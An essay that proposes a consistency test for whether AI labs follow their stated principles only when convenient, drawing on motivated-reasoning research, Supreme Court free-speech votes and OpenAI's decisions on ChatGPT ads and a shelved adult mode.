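# Selective use of principles by AI labs as a sign of motivated reasoning

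## What the consistency test is and how to run it

When an AI lab changes course, it often explains itself by naming a value, such as wider access to AI, its users' freedom, democratic leadership in the technology, or the need for careful developers to be among those building the most capable models. Many of these changes also bring in money or strengthen the lab's position. Either motive would have led to the same decision, so an outsider can't easily tell which one did. The consistency test can help answer that question by comparing how often a lab follows the value when doing so benefits the lab with how often it does so when that hurts it.

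OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT shows the difficulty. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on January 16, announced a test of ads in the United States on the free version and on Go, an $8-a-month plan. The stated reason was that ads would let more people use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". On the same day, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the decision as part of an effort to diversify revenue before a possible stock market listing. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the ad business at $1 billion in annualized revenue by August 31, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October 21, reported 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

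The access reason could still be true. A free service for more than a billion weekly users is expensive to run, and ads can help pay for it. OpenAI has also been open about the commercial side. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a panel at Davos that the company needed a "strong business model" to bring AI to the wider population, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, had once described ads as a "last resort", according to Storyboard18. His change of mind fits both explanations, since OpenAI could have concluded that it needed ads whether its main aim was access or revenue.

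The January post also makes a promise that is easier to check: "We prioritize user trust and user experience over revenue." Such a promise constrains OpenAI only when trust and revenue conflict. Samantha Jacobson, OpenAI's vice president of monetization partnerships, repeated it to advertisers in New York in October. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* responded that people would judge the pledge by what the ad business does when its $2.5 billion revenue target gets harder to hit.

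A stated principle is a general value that a lab publicly gives as its reason for a decision. A convenient occasion is a decision in which following the principle also helps the lab's revenue or position, and a costly occasion is one in which following it would hurt them. Launching ads was a convenient occasion for the principle of access. A weak quarter in which more intrusive ads would make up the revenue shortfall would be a costly occasion for the principle of trust.

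### Motivated reasoning and pretext

A lab whose reasons seem suspect may be engaged in motivated reasoning rather than lying. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the experiments on how wishes affect judgement and distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Motivated reasoning, in the sense that matters for labs, is the directional kind, in which the conclusion people want steers their reasoning, often without their noticing.

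In Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. Their search is biased because they look through their memory for beliefs and rules that favour the conclusion and stop before reaching those that don't. They then mistake the result for an objective judgement, without realising that a different wish would have led them to different rules, and that on another occasion they might be able to justify the opposite conclusion.

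In one experiment, Kunda and a colleague led some subjects to believe that extraversion helps people succeed academically and others to believe that introversion does. Each group then rated itself higher on the trait it had heard praised. Most subjects were extraverts, though, and those who heard introversion praised still called themselves extraverts, but less strongly. In a follow-up study, people who had learned that introversion was desirable recalled more memories of their own introverted behavior, and recalled them first. A company with several values in its mission statement is in a somewhat similar position. It can truthfully cite safety, access, competition with China or the freedom of its users, and which of these comes to mind may depend on its incentives at the time.

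A pretext, unlike motivated reasoning, is a reason the speaker gives others while knowing it is not the real one. The consistency test can't distinguish the two because both produce the same record: the lab follows the principle when doing so benefits the lab and finds an exception when it doesn't. Showing a pretext requires evidence of what the speaker knew, such as an internal email that gives the real reason. The test can show only that an incentive influences the lab's decisions, which is usually enough to predict the next one.

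For years, critics of research on motivated reasoning argued that people reach self-serving conclusions because those conclusions look more plausible given what they already believed, not because they want them to be true. OpenAI's staff, for example, may have thought long before January 2026 that cheap, ad-funded products are how technology reaches poor people. A single decision can't show whether a prior belief or a wish explains it, but a series of decisions can help, because the prior belief stays roughly constant while the incentive reverses. If the lab's behaviour reverses along with the incentive, the belief alone doesn't explain it.

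Kunda thought the evidence was strong that people's wishes bias their reasoning, but conceded that the case for the proposed mechanism, a one-sided search of memory, was "by no means ironclad". The experiments were also done on individuals, whereas a company reasons through meetings, memos and lawyers, which may correct a bias or supply more arguments for it.

### Two earlier versions of the idea

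In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Heraclitus held that nothing stays the same from one moment to the next, so when a rancher catches him, he argues that the cow isn't the one the rancher bought. But when he wants to deposit the proceeds in a bank, he relies on the ordinary idea of identity. His fault is applying his theory only when it helps him take other people's cows.

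Alexander allows two honest ways of holding a demanding principle. A "holy madman" lives by it entirely, while a "worldly scholar" makes some concessions to it and otherwise gets on with life. Almost no company could live by a principle of universal access without going bankrupt, so a lab that follows its principle only part of the time may still be a worldly scholar. The rustler differs in that his exceptions all favor the same side. To check for this, Alexander proposes asking whether the speaker would apply the same argument to everything else.

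Gregory Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, gives the example of Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says that the opera is best for that too. It would be quite a coincidence if the same donation were best for both, so Eleanor may reasonably suspect that Oliver started with the opera as his conclusion. Lewis notes that Oliver could be biased and still be right. He also notes that the suspicion applies mostly to claims that something is best on two measures, because it is quite common for something to be good on both.

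OpenAI makes the milder claim that ads can support broad access, not that they are the best way to widen it. The milder claim is plausible, so the overlap between principle and profit is little more than a reason to look further. The cases to examine are those where following the principle would go against the lab's interests.

### The procedure

The first step is to write down the stated principle in the lab's own words, with the date and the speaker. A loose paraphrase makes it easier for the tester to reach the conclusion they prefer. In one of the studies Kunda reviewed, people were more likely to rate themselves above average on traits open to several readings, and this tendency shrank when they had to use a specific definition. "Access" and "trust" are also open to several readings, so the tester has to define them before anyone looks at the results.

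Whoever runs the test should also write down any scope conditions the lab attached to its principle, meaning limits on when the principle applies. These count for more if the lab stated them before needing them. In the January post, for example, before it had run any ads, OpenAI ruled out showing them to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be, or near topics such as health and politics. The tester should also note whether the principle is collective, meaning a rule of the form "no one should do this", because a lab that holds such a principle may not feel bound by it once others break it.

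The next step is to list every occasion the principle covers before scoring any of them. The list should follow a rule that someone else could apply, such as including every decision about the free product's price, usage limits and geographical reach in the two years after the statement. Without a rule, someone who asks whether a lab is hypocritical is likely to remember the cases where it was. In another experiment from Kunda's review, subjects read a long account of a person and some days later judged whether that person suited a particular job. Those asked about a job for an extravert reported more extraverted facts, and those asked about a job for an introvert reported more introverted ones.

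The next step is to sort the occasions into convenient and burdensome ones, based on what the lab could foresee when it decided. A decision that turned out to be profitable may have looked expensive at the time. The sorting should also reflect what is burdensome for that particular lab. A research budget that sounds enormous may be a small inconvenience to a company with billions in revenue, while a two-month delay to a flagship model may hurt it a great deal. Occasions that don't fit either group are better set aside.

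The next step is to score each occasion by whether the lab did what the principle, as written, called for. It helps to have someone other than the person who sorted the occasions do the scoring. Half-kept promises are common, and the simplest way to handle them is to calculate the results twice, counting the doubtful cases first as kept and then as broken, and see whether the answer changes.

The last step is to look for the best innocent explanation of any pattern that appears, and to look harder than feels natural. Kunda describes subjects who judged research more harshly when it went against their views. Telling them to be objective and unbiased made no difference, but asking them what they would have concluded if the same study had come out the other way eliminated the bias. The equivalent here is to ask whether the same excuse would still be persuasive if it came from a lab one likes,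 or from one that lost money by its decision.

### A worked calculation

Suppose the list contains five convenient occasions and five inconvenient ones, and consider two explanations of the lab's behaviour. If the principle guides its decisions, assume the lab follows the principle on 90% of convenient occasions and 60% of inconvenient ones. If the incentive guides them, assume the figures are 90% and 10%. Nobody has measured these rates, which are only for illustrating the arithmetic. The 60% allows for the worldly scholar.

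The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. When the lab followed its principle on a convenient occasion, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1. Even fifty such occasions therefore don't help us decide between the two explanations. This is the most useful result in the calculation, because a lab's announcements are mostly about convenient occasions.

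Costly occasions are different. Say the lab followed its principle on one of the five. The probability of exactly one in five is:

- if the principle guides the lab: 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 0.077
- if the incentive guides the lab: 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.328

The second number is about 4.3 times the first, so the evidence favours the incentive explanation by about 4.3 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should now put the chance that the principle guides the lab at 19%. Someone who began with 4 to 1 odds in favour of the principle should now be near even odds.

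If the lab followed its principle on three of the five occasions, the two probabilities are 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346 and 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, so the evidence favours the principle by about 43 to 1. The ratio is this high because, under the assumed rates, each time the lab keeps to its principle against its interests, the odds in its favour are multiplied by 6 (0.6 / 0.1), while each breach divides them by only 2.25 (0.9 / 0.4). Keeping to the principle once therefore outweighs two breaches, which may surprise people who treat a single breach as proof of hypocrisy.

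The calculations above treat the five occasions as independent, but they seldom are, since one chief executive, lawsuit or funding round may have influenced several of them. The beta-binomial, a standard model for clustered outcomes, accounts for this by letting the lab's underlying rate vary around 60% or 10% instead of fixing it there. The table gives the odds for each score, first with independent occasions and then with a modest correlation of 0.2 between any two of them.

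| Costly occasions followed, out of 5 | Independent occasions | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 to 1 for the incentive | 12 to 1 for the incentive |
| 1 | 4.3 to 1 for the incentive | 1.5 to 1 for the incentive |
| 2 | 3.2 to 1 for the principle | 2.4 to 1 for the principle |
| 3 | 43 to 1 for the principle | 6.7 to 1 for the principle |
| 4 | 576 to 1 for the principle | 19 to 1 for the principle |

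With the correlation, one out of five is hardly evidence against the principle, because even prior odds lead to a probability of 40% for the principle instead of 19%. Stronger dependence can reverse the conclusion. If the four breaches all came from one decision, such as a single pricing plan introduced in four regions, the lab made only two decisions, one in line with its principle and one against it, and the odds become 2.7 to 1 in favour of the principle. Likewise, if the three good deeds in the 43 to 1 case were really one deed, the odds drop to about 1.2 to 1. The test should therefore count decisions rather than announcements, since a lab may issue several announcements about the same decision.

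The two explanations are also simplifications, and most labs presumably fall somewhere between them. This makes the odds less exact, but it doesn't change which occasions are informative.

### Objections

The most common defence of a lab is that values conflict. A company can care about access and still restrict a product because it is dangerous or because the law requires it. The calculation therefore assumes that even a principled lab will sometimes depart from its principle, and the result depends heavily on how many exceptions it allows. If a principled lab would follow its principle on just 40% of costly occasions, then a record of one out of five favours the incentive explanation by only 1.3 to 1.

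But if a lab restricts access out of genuine concern for safety, it should sometimes do so even when granting access would have earned it more money. If it restricts access only when granting it would be expensive, safety probably isn't the real reason.

A stronger version of the defence treats revenue as part of the principle. Free access costs money, so a lab that gives up income today may offer less access tomorrow. OpenAI has some grounds for saying this about ads, and Altman cited infrastructure costs when he confirmed them. But a lab could use this argument to excuse any profitable decision. Outsiders can check the argument only if the lab says in advance where it stops applying, and OpenAI has at least tried to set such a limit by promising to put trust ahead of revenue.

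A lab may also reply that it was consistent because the facts of the two cases differ. They often do, since no two decisions are exactly alike. The useful question is whether the lab, or a neutral person, would have called the difference relevant before knowing which treatment would make the lab more money. So a limit on a principle counts for more if the lab stated it before the dispute began than if it added it partway through. A late limit still counts for something, because people do learn what they meant by a principle when they face a hard case. But it then becomes part of the principle, and the lab should keep to it the next time, even when that goes against its interests.

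A chief executive's podcast remark, a policy team's submission to a government and a product manager's blog post may give three different reasons for the same decision, and a critic can always find two that clash. The remedy is to hold the company only to official statements and statements by people with authority over the decision, and to score its actions, not what its employees wrote about them. Variety in the stated reasons sometimes counts in the lab's favour. Friar gave both access and the business model as reasons in the same talk, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that access was a cover story.

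Critics also have motives, and they choose their examples, just as a lab's press office chooses examples that favor the lab. Suppose a lab follows its principle on 12 of 20 costly occasions, which is the number expected of a principled lab in the calculation. A critic who writes about only five of the eight breaches can report a score of zero out of five, or 58 to 1 against the lab. The record that critics work from is already biased against labs, because breaches make news, while a lucrative product that a lab quietly declined to build may never become known.

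*Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*, a February 2026 opinion piece in RealClearMarkets, shows how this happens without bad faith. In it, Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a dean at the University of Baltimore, is suspicious of Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, because its altruism and its interests line up "a bit too neatly". His main evidence is its lobbying for regulation, which could shut out smaller rivals. That is a convenient occasion, so by itself it can't separate the two explanations. The article also mentions that Anthropic had vowed to keep its models out of domestic surveillance and robot warfare, and that the Pentagon threatened a penalty that could cost it far more than its $200 million contract. On the face of it, that is a costly occasion, which does help separate them, though Sheehan presents it as an irony.

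Dan Kahan, a Yale professor who studies how people's commitments shape their reading of evidence, writes in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that careful, systematic analysis is open to the same bias as gut reaction. Some studies, he notes, have found it in expert scientists. He adds that this ought to humble us, unless motivated reasoning leads us to see it only in people who disagree with us. Making the list before the scores is a partial protection. A better one is for someone who likes the lab to write the list with someone who doesn't.

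A lab that turns down a contract on principle may also gain recruits, customers and goodwill, so that an apparently costly occasion was a convenient one all along. Jacobson's promise to protect trust at the expense of revenue is partly of this kind, since people who stop trusting ChatGPT will stop telling it the things that make its ads worth buying. In the calculation, these hidden gains raise the rate at which a lab guided by its incentive would follow the principle anyway. If that rate is 30% rather than 10%, a score of three out of five favours the principle by only 2.6 to 1, down from 43 to 1. A score of one out of five changes little and still favours the incentive, by about 4.7 to 1.

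Critics can take this reply too far, however. Nearly every sacrifice has some benefit, and if a critic counts every benefit as proof of self-interest, nothing the lab does could refute the claim. It is fairer to ask whether the people deciding could reasonably have expected the gain to exceed the loss.

Finally, the test can only detect inconsistency in a lab that professes principles. At the end of the Slate Star Codex essay, the Sophist Protagoras boasts that he alone was consistent, because he had said from the start that his self-interest determined the truth. A company that announced it would do whatever paid best would always pass the test, but it might well behave worse than a lab that keeps an expensive promise three times out of five.

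## Experiments and court votes that show principles used selectively

The consistency test assumes that people apply a general principle more readily when they like the conclusion it supports. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested this with consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it has the best overall results, which can justify killing one innocent person to save many. They gave people the same moral dilemma and changed only the identity of the person who dies.

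The researchers first asked 238 students which facts about a victim ought to matter in such a decision. Most students (87%) said race was irrelevant, and the same share said nationality was. Liberals and conservatives didn't reliably disagree. Without this step, someone who treated a Black victim differently from a white one could have argued that race was a legitimate reason.

### The same dilemma with different names

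In the trolley experiment, 88 students at the University of California, Irvine, read about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. In half the copies, the man was "Tyrone Payton" and the people on the bus were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the rest, he was "Chip Ellsworth III" and they belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers never mentioned race but expected the names to suggest it. The students rated the act and general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number. Liberal students endorsed consequentialism more when Chip died than when Tyrone did, while the more conservative students answered about the same either way.

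Because this story changed the apparent race of the people on the bus as well as the victim's, the researchers ran another version that varied only the victim's name. The 176 participants were Cornell students and adults from a public area in Southern California. They read about someone who throws a man off an overcrowded lifeboat to stop it sinking, when the man is so badly injured that he will die anyway. Liberals again showed the bias, though more weakly. When the researchers asked the Californian adults whether they would have answered differently had the victim been of another race, 92% said no. Many of them were probably sincere, as Kunda's account would predict, and an executive who says that revenue played no part in a decision may be sincere too.

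To test whether the liberals were applying a principle that a Black man's life should count for more because of past injustice, the researchers gave 38 students both trolley stories, in varying order. If the students had thought race mattered, their answers should have changed between the stories. Instead, 24 of the 38 gave exactly the same ratings twice, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Liberals who read about Tyrone first rejected the sacrifice and then rejected it for Chip too. Those who read about Chip first were more accepting, and remained so when the victim was Tyrone. All 38 students said that race should not be a factor.

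People who see two cases side by side stay consistent with their first answer, so the selectivity shows up only when the cases come separately. In the experiment, different people read different stories. A lab would face the cases months or years apart, perhaps with different teams deciding. Asking a lab what it would do if the situation were reversed is therefore fairly useless, because whoever answers can see both cases and will make them match. The evidence has to come from decisions the lab made before anyone compared them.

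A lab could also use the result to correct itself, by looking up its earlier decisions under a principle before making a new one. That would make it consistent but not necessarily right, since whichever case the students happened to read first determined their answer to both cases. The experiment also doesn't show how long a first answer influences later ones. The students only turned a page between cases, whereas a lab may have changed its policy team twice between decisions.

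### Iraq and the patriotism experiment

Liberals were the selective group in all the experiments on race, which might suggest that the left is more prone to selectivity. To test this, the researchers gave 144 students in Irvine and Fresno a story about the Iraq war, then in its early stages. In one version, American forces attack insurgent leaders, knowing that the attack may kill innocent Iraqis. In the other, insurgents attack American forces and American civilians die. Conservatives accepted the civilian deaths more readily when the victims were Iraqi, while liberals showed no reliable difference. The side that cared more about the issue seems to have been the selective one. A critic should therefore expect selectivity from labs he likes as well as labs he dislikes, but about different principles.

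The earlier experiments relied on political feelings that participants already had, and liberals differ from conservatives in many other ways. The last experiment tried to create the motive by having 92 students unscramble sentences before reading the Iraq story. Some students' sentences contained patriotic words such as "flag" and "loyal", and others' contained multicultural words such as "diversity" and "equal". After the patriotic words, students rated an American attack that killed Iraqi civilians at 4.17 on a seven-point scale of consequentialism, against 3.59 after the multicultural words. The words made no reliable difference when insurgents killed Americans.

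### How far to trust the experiments

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually treat anything under 0.05 as a finding. The main results of the five experiments had p-values of about 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.05. Even if the true effects were as large as those measured, repeating any one experiment with the same number of people would reach the 0.05 threshold only 50% to 75% of the time, and all five would reach it about 7% of the time. Five successes out of five is therefore more than we should expect. The most likely reason is that researchers and journals in those years tended to leave failed studies unpublished, which made the published effects look larger than they were.

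The reported statistics for the experiment with both stories appear to count each student's two answers as separate observations, although the answers were almost identical. By a rough calculation, counting each student once would raise the p-value for the political bias from 0.03 to about 0.13. The 0.98 correlation doesn't depend on how the answers are counted and is the most reliable number in the paper.

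The patriotism experiment is the only one that manipulated the motive, but it is the least reliable. It used priming, in which researchers expose people to words to try to shift their later judgements without their noticing. Several famous priming results have since failed to replicate. The samples in the race experiments also leaned left, so the "more conservative" participants may have been close to the centre.

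No direct replication seems to have appeared since 2009. *Observers’ motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors’ intent* reports a looser parallel, in which relatively liberal participants judged a conservative more harshly than a liberal for causing the same outcome without a malevolent aim. But that experiment concerned blame, not the choice of a principle. The experiments make selective use of principles plausible but give little indication of how large the effect is.

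### Free-speech votes on the Supreme Court

Court votes avoid some of these weaknesses because the decisions are real and there are thousands of them. *Do Justices Defend the Speech They Hate?* (Epstein, Parker and Segal, 2018) examined US Supreme Court justices' votes in freedom-of-expression cases between the 1953 and 2014 terms. Political scientists had long assumed that liberal justices protect speech and conservative ones allow governments to regulate it. Epstein and colleagues tested whether justices instead protect speech by people on their own side, which psychologists call in-group bias.

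Their data covered 4,644 votes by 33 justices in 530 cases. They recorded whether each vote supported the claim to free expression and whether the speech in each case was liberal (such as a protest against a war) or conservative (such as a protest outside an abortion clinic). They placed the justices on a scale from conservative to liberal using scores based on newspaper editorials written before each justice joined the court, so the votes themselves didn't determine who counted as a liberal. A statistical model adjusted for other features of the case, such as whether the challenged law was federal and how the lower court had ruled.

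When the law was liberal, the most liberal justices in the model had a 92% chance of supporting liberal speech and a 52% chance of supporting conservative speech. The most conservative justices had a 12% chance of supporting liberal speech and a 45% chance of supporting conservative speech. The unadjusted percentages show smaller gaps because they average over whole groups of justices.

| Justices | Supported liberal speech | Supported conservative speech |
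|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 37.6% | 57.1% |
| Moderate | 37.7% | 54.7% |
| Liberal | 76.3% | 54.7% |

The moderates don't fit the theory well. They have no obvious side, yet they favoured conservative speech by 17 points, almost as much as the conservatives did (19.5). One possible reason is that the liberal speakers who reached the court had weaker legal claims on average. Many of them were associated with communist groups or were challenging obscenity laws. In that case much of the conservatives' gap would come from differences between the cases, and the clearest sign of selectivity would be the liberals' gap of 21.6 points in the opposite direction. The full model adjusts for some of these differences, but it assumes that the effect of ideology changes steadily from right to left, so it can't show whether the moderates depart from that pattern.

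Epstein and colleagues reran the analysis in several ways. Because lawyers can present a clinic protest as a question of privacy or of speech, one rerun used only the 2,196 votes in cases that raised no legal issue besides free expression, and the pattern held. In the 373 votes from the court under Chief Justice Roberts, the main interaction between a justice's ideology and the speaker's side pointed the same way but was no longer statistically reliable. In their view, in-group bias explains why a justice wants an outcome, and motivated reasoning explains how the justice builds the argument for it. Their data cover votes and can't show what a justice was thinking.

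### The dispute over the coding

The New York Times reported on an earlier version of the study, with 4,519 votes in 516 cases, in May 2014. Its table of individual justices showed that Antonin Scalia had supported 65% of conservative speakers and 21% of liberal ones. Salon wrote of his "Free Speech Hypocrisy". Todd Pettys, a law professor at the University of Iowa, objected in *Free Expression, In-Group Bias, and the Court's Conservatives* that the study contained coding errors, superficial readings of cases and doubtful judgements about who was on which side.

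One of Pettys's examples was a 2008 case in which the Republican, Democratic and Libertarian parties all challenged an election law in Washington State. Epstein and colleagues had counted the speech as conservative because the law expanded voter participation and weakened entrenched parties. Their reasoning is defensible, but someone else could easily have classified the speech differently. Pettys also thought the evidence against John Roberts and Samuel Alito was thin, since it rested on 27 votes by Roberts and 24 by Alito. He suspected that in-group bias had made some readers quick to believe a study that embarrassed their opponents.

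In *A Response to a Critique of Our Study on In-Group Bias*, Epstein, Parker and Segal (2014) called parts of Pettys's critique "amateur social science". By their count, Pettys had examined about a quarter of their 1,548 coding decisions and challenged 36. They rejected 29 of the challenges as disagreements about rules and corrected the other seven cases. When they reran the model, the central effect became slightly stronger.

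The reply is convincing about the court as a whole, but less so about individual justices. The percentages imply that one vote moved Roberts from supporting 2 of 13 liberal speakers to 1 of 13, and one vote moved Alito from supporting 7 of 13 conservative speakers to 6 of 13. After the correction, Alito had supported 1 of 11 liberal speakers and 6 of 13 conservative ones, a difference that would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Roberts's gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so the argument about him depends on whether the researchers classified the cases correctly.

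The better answer to Pettys is in the 2018 article. Many of his objections arose because he classified cases by who was speaking, while Epstein and colleagues classified them by what the person said. So they redid the analysis by speaker, which changed the coding of about a fifth of the remaining votes, and got almost the same result. Anyone who scores a lab's decisions could likewise publish the list of decisions, the scores, and the results under both their own rules and a critic's.

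### What carries over to companies

In the court data, judges used principles selectively even though their job is to apply them. They have to give reasons in public and follow precedent, and colleagues who disagree are quick to point out their inconsistencies. A company has fewer of these checks, so it would be surprising if it were immune.

Justices cast dozens or hundreds of votes on one principle, while a lab may face only a handful of occasions when following its principle would hurt it. The justices were also only moderately selective. Suppose one lab follows its principle 57% of the time whether or not doing so would hurt it, while another drops from 57% to 38% when it would. These are the conservative justices' raw rates. If a lab followed its principle on three of five occasions when doing so would hurt it, the evidence would favour the first kind of lab by only 1.6 to 1. It would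 typically take about 30 independent occasions of this kind for the evidence to reach 10 to 1 in either direction. A short list of cases can therefore catch a lab that nearly always abandons its principle when following it would hurt, but would often miss a lab as mildly biased as the justices.

Court votes are also useful evidence because nine people vote on the same case. If the conservatives reject a claim that the moderates accept, the difference can't be due to the facts. Labs rarely have to make the same decision at the same time, and their finances differ, so an innocent explanation for their different choices is usually possible. When several labs do receive the same demand from a customer or a government, their answers are better evidence than decisions one lab made years apart. The moderate justices' votes also suggest how someone without a stake would have voted. For a lab, the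 closest comparison might be a university or a nonprofit that faces the same choice.

Justices and companies also have different motives. A justice earns nothing when a pro-life protester wins and is supposed to ignore which side the speaker is on, so any gap in how a justice treats the two sides is a failure by the court's own standards. A company has to consider money, so a similar gap is less damaging unless the company had promised to put the principle before revenue, as OpenAI did with user trust.

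### Counting OpenAI's words

There is little systematic data on how labs use the language of principle. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted how often words such as "ethics" and "safety" appeared in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article with the most uses announced a new chief compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. Mentions of safety, risk and ethics all peaked in 2024, with 687 for safety, 386 for risk and 7 for ethics.

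The word appeared more often in OpenAI's research publications, in 31 of 180 (17%). Outsiders had co-written two of the three where it appeared most. Word choice seems to depend on the audience, so a tester who reads only a lab's blog may miss principles that its researchers state elsewhere.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in significant ethics-washing, which means using ethics to protect its reputation without letting it constrain decisions. Their counts don't establish that. A company using ethics as a cover would presumably mention it more than seven times in a year. They argue that "safety" has taken over that role and leaves out questions of justice and of who is affected. That may be true, but safety is also an ethical concern, and they didn't compare OpenAI's words with its decisions. The figures are also yearly totals, so they rise when OpenAI publishes more.

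The collection could still support a better test, which would apply the consistency test to the values cited in articles that announce decisions. If "safety" appeared mostly when caution required little sacrifice and "access" mostly when expansion was profitable, that would be evidence of the kind of selectivity the experiments looked for. The test should use archived copies because tags can change. OpenAI's essay "Planning for AGI and beyond" carried the tag "Safety & Alignment" in 2023, and Wilfley and colleagues later found it under "Safety" alone.

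## User freedom and privacy at OpenAI

OpenAI's decisions can show whether a principle constrains it, but word counts can't. The freedom of adult users and the privacy of their chats have both come up often enough since 2025 to test. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published on September 16, 2025, Altman (2025) set out both principles, along with the protection of teenagers, and opened by admitting that these principles conflict.

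He compared conversations with an AI to those with a doctor or lawyer, which the law protects, and said OpenAI was asking policymakers for the same protection. There would be exceptions, as automated systems would look for serious misuse and human reviewers might see the worst cases, such as threats to someone's life.

OpenAI also said that users should be free to use ChatGPT as they want, "within very broad bounds of safety". It wouldn't flirt by default, but it should if an adult asked. It shouldn't explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. OpenAI's internal phrase for this was "Treat our adult users like adults".

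Altman put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. OpenAI was building a system to estimate people's ages from how they use ChatGPT, and it would treat them as under 18 when in doubt. In some countries it might also ask for identity documents, and Altman thought this was worth the loss of privacy for adults. If a teenager was thinking about suicide, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

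Altman didn't rank the principles for adults. He said their freedom should extend as far as possible "without causing harm", but not whether that includes harm they do to themselves. He had come closer to an answer in an August post, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), which called user freedom "a core principle". He wrote that treating adults like adults would sometimes mean pushing back to make sure they got what they "really want", though he added that this wasn't yet OpenAI's official position. He stated this scope condition before most of the decisions below, but it is broad enough to justify almost any refusal.

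### Adult mode

In a podcast that same August, the video journalist Cleo Abram asked Altman to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning the AI race. He said OpenAI could do a lot to increase growth or revenue in the short term, and was sometimes tempted to. When she pressed him for an example, he thought for five seconds and said, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet", according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*.

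On October 14, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, citing the principle of treating adult users like adults. Critics included the investor Mark Cuban, who doubted that OpenAI could keep minors out, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to R-rated films, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises a later Wall Street Journal report that Altman had also suggested erotica would boost growth and revenue.

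In August, Altman cited sexual content as easy money that OpenAI could resist, and in October he presented allowing it as a matter of respect for users' freedom. The products differ, since the August example was an animated companion and OpenAI planned to launch adult mode with text only. But his August answer shows he knew sexual content would make money, so the October announcement was a convenient time to appeal to freedom.

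The launch of ChatGPT's adult mode slipped from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said that the company wanted better age prediction first. In early March, OpenAI postponed it again. A spokesperson said that other work was a higher priority for more users, but that "we still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. In mid-March, the launch still seemed about a month away, according to Futurism. On March 25, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the project on hold indefinitely, and the company confirmed this to the newspaper, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026). In September 2026, the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

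Reports gave several reasons for the hold, including opposition from OpenAI's own advisers. The company had introduced them in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), hours before Altman's announcement, which surprised his staff. When OpenAI briefed the council in January, its members unanimously objected that erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

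Another reason was the age check, which at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that could have let in up to 12 million of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a figure of about 10%. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Some adults also complained that ChatGPT mistook them for teenagers. A stricter setting would have let in fewer minors but locked out more adults.

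The Next Web reported that OpenAI models trained on data that included sexual content produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some employees warned of compulsive use, and others doubted that the project fitted the company's mission.

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". They were more interested in a "super app" for businesses that would combine ChatGPT with its coding tools. OpenAI was already moving that way, and it shut down its video app, Sora, that same week. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* describes this as a turn towards business products and away from what OpenAI called "side quests". It adds that investors had seen regulators and the public turn on Elon Musk's xAI after users of its chatbot Grok flooded X with images that undressed people, some of them minors. heise online's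 *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reported that investors' criticism and resistance inside the company were decisive.

### Harm or incentive

The order of events supports the view that commercial incentives drove OpenAI's decision. In January, OpenAI still planned to launch, even though it knew its advisers' objections and its own published ranking put teenagers' safety ahead of adults' freedom. By late March, investors had judged the rewards too small for the risk, and OpenAI stopped. The commercial case had changed in those two months, but the advisers' arguments presumably hadn't changed much.

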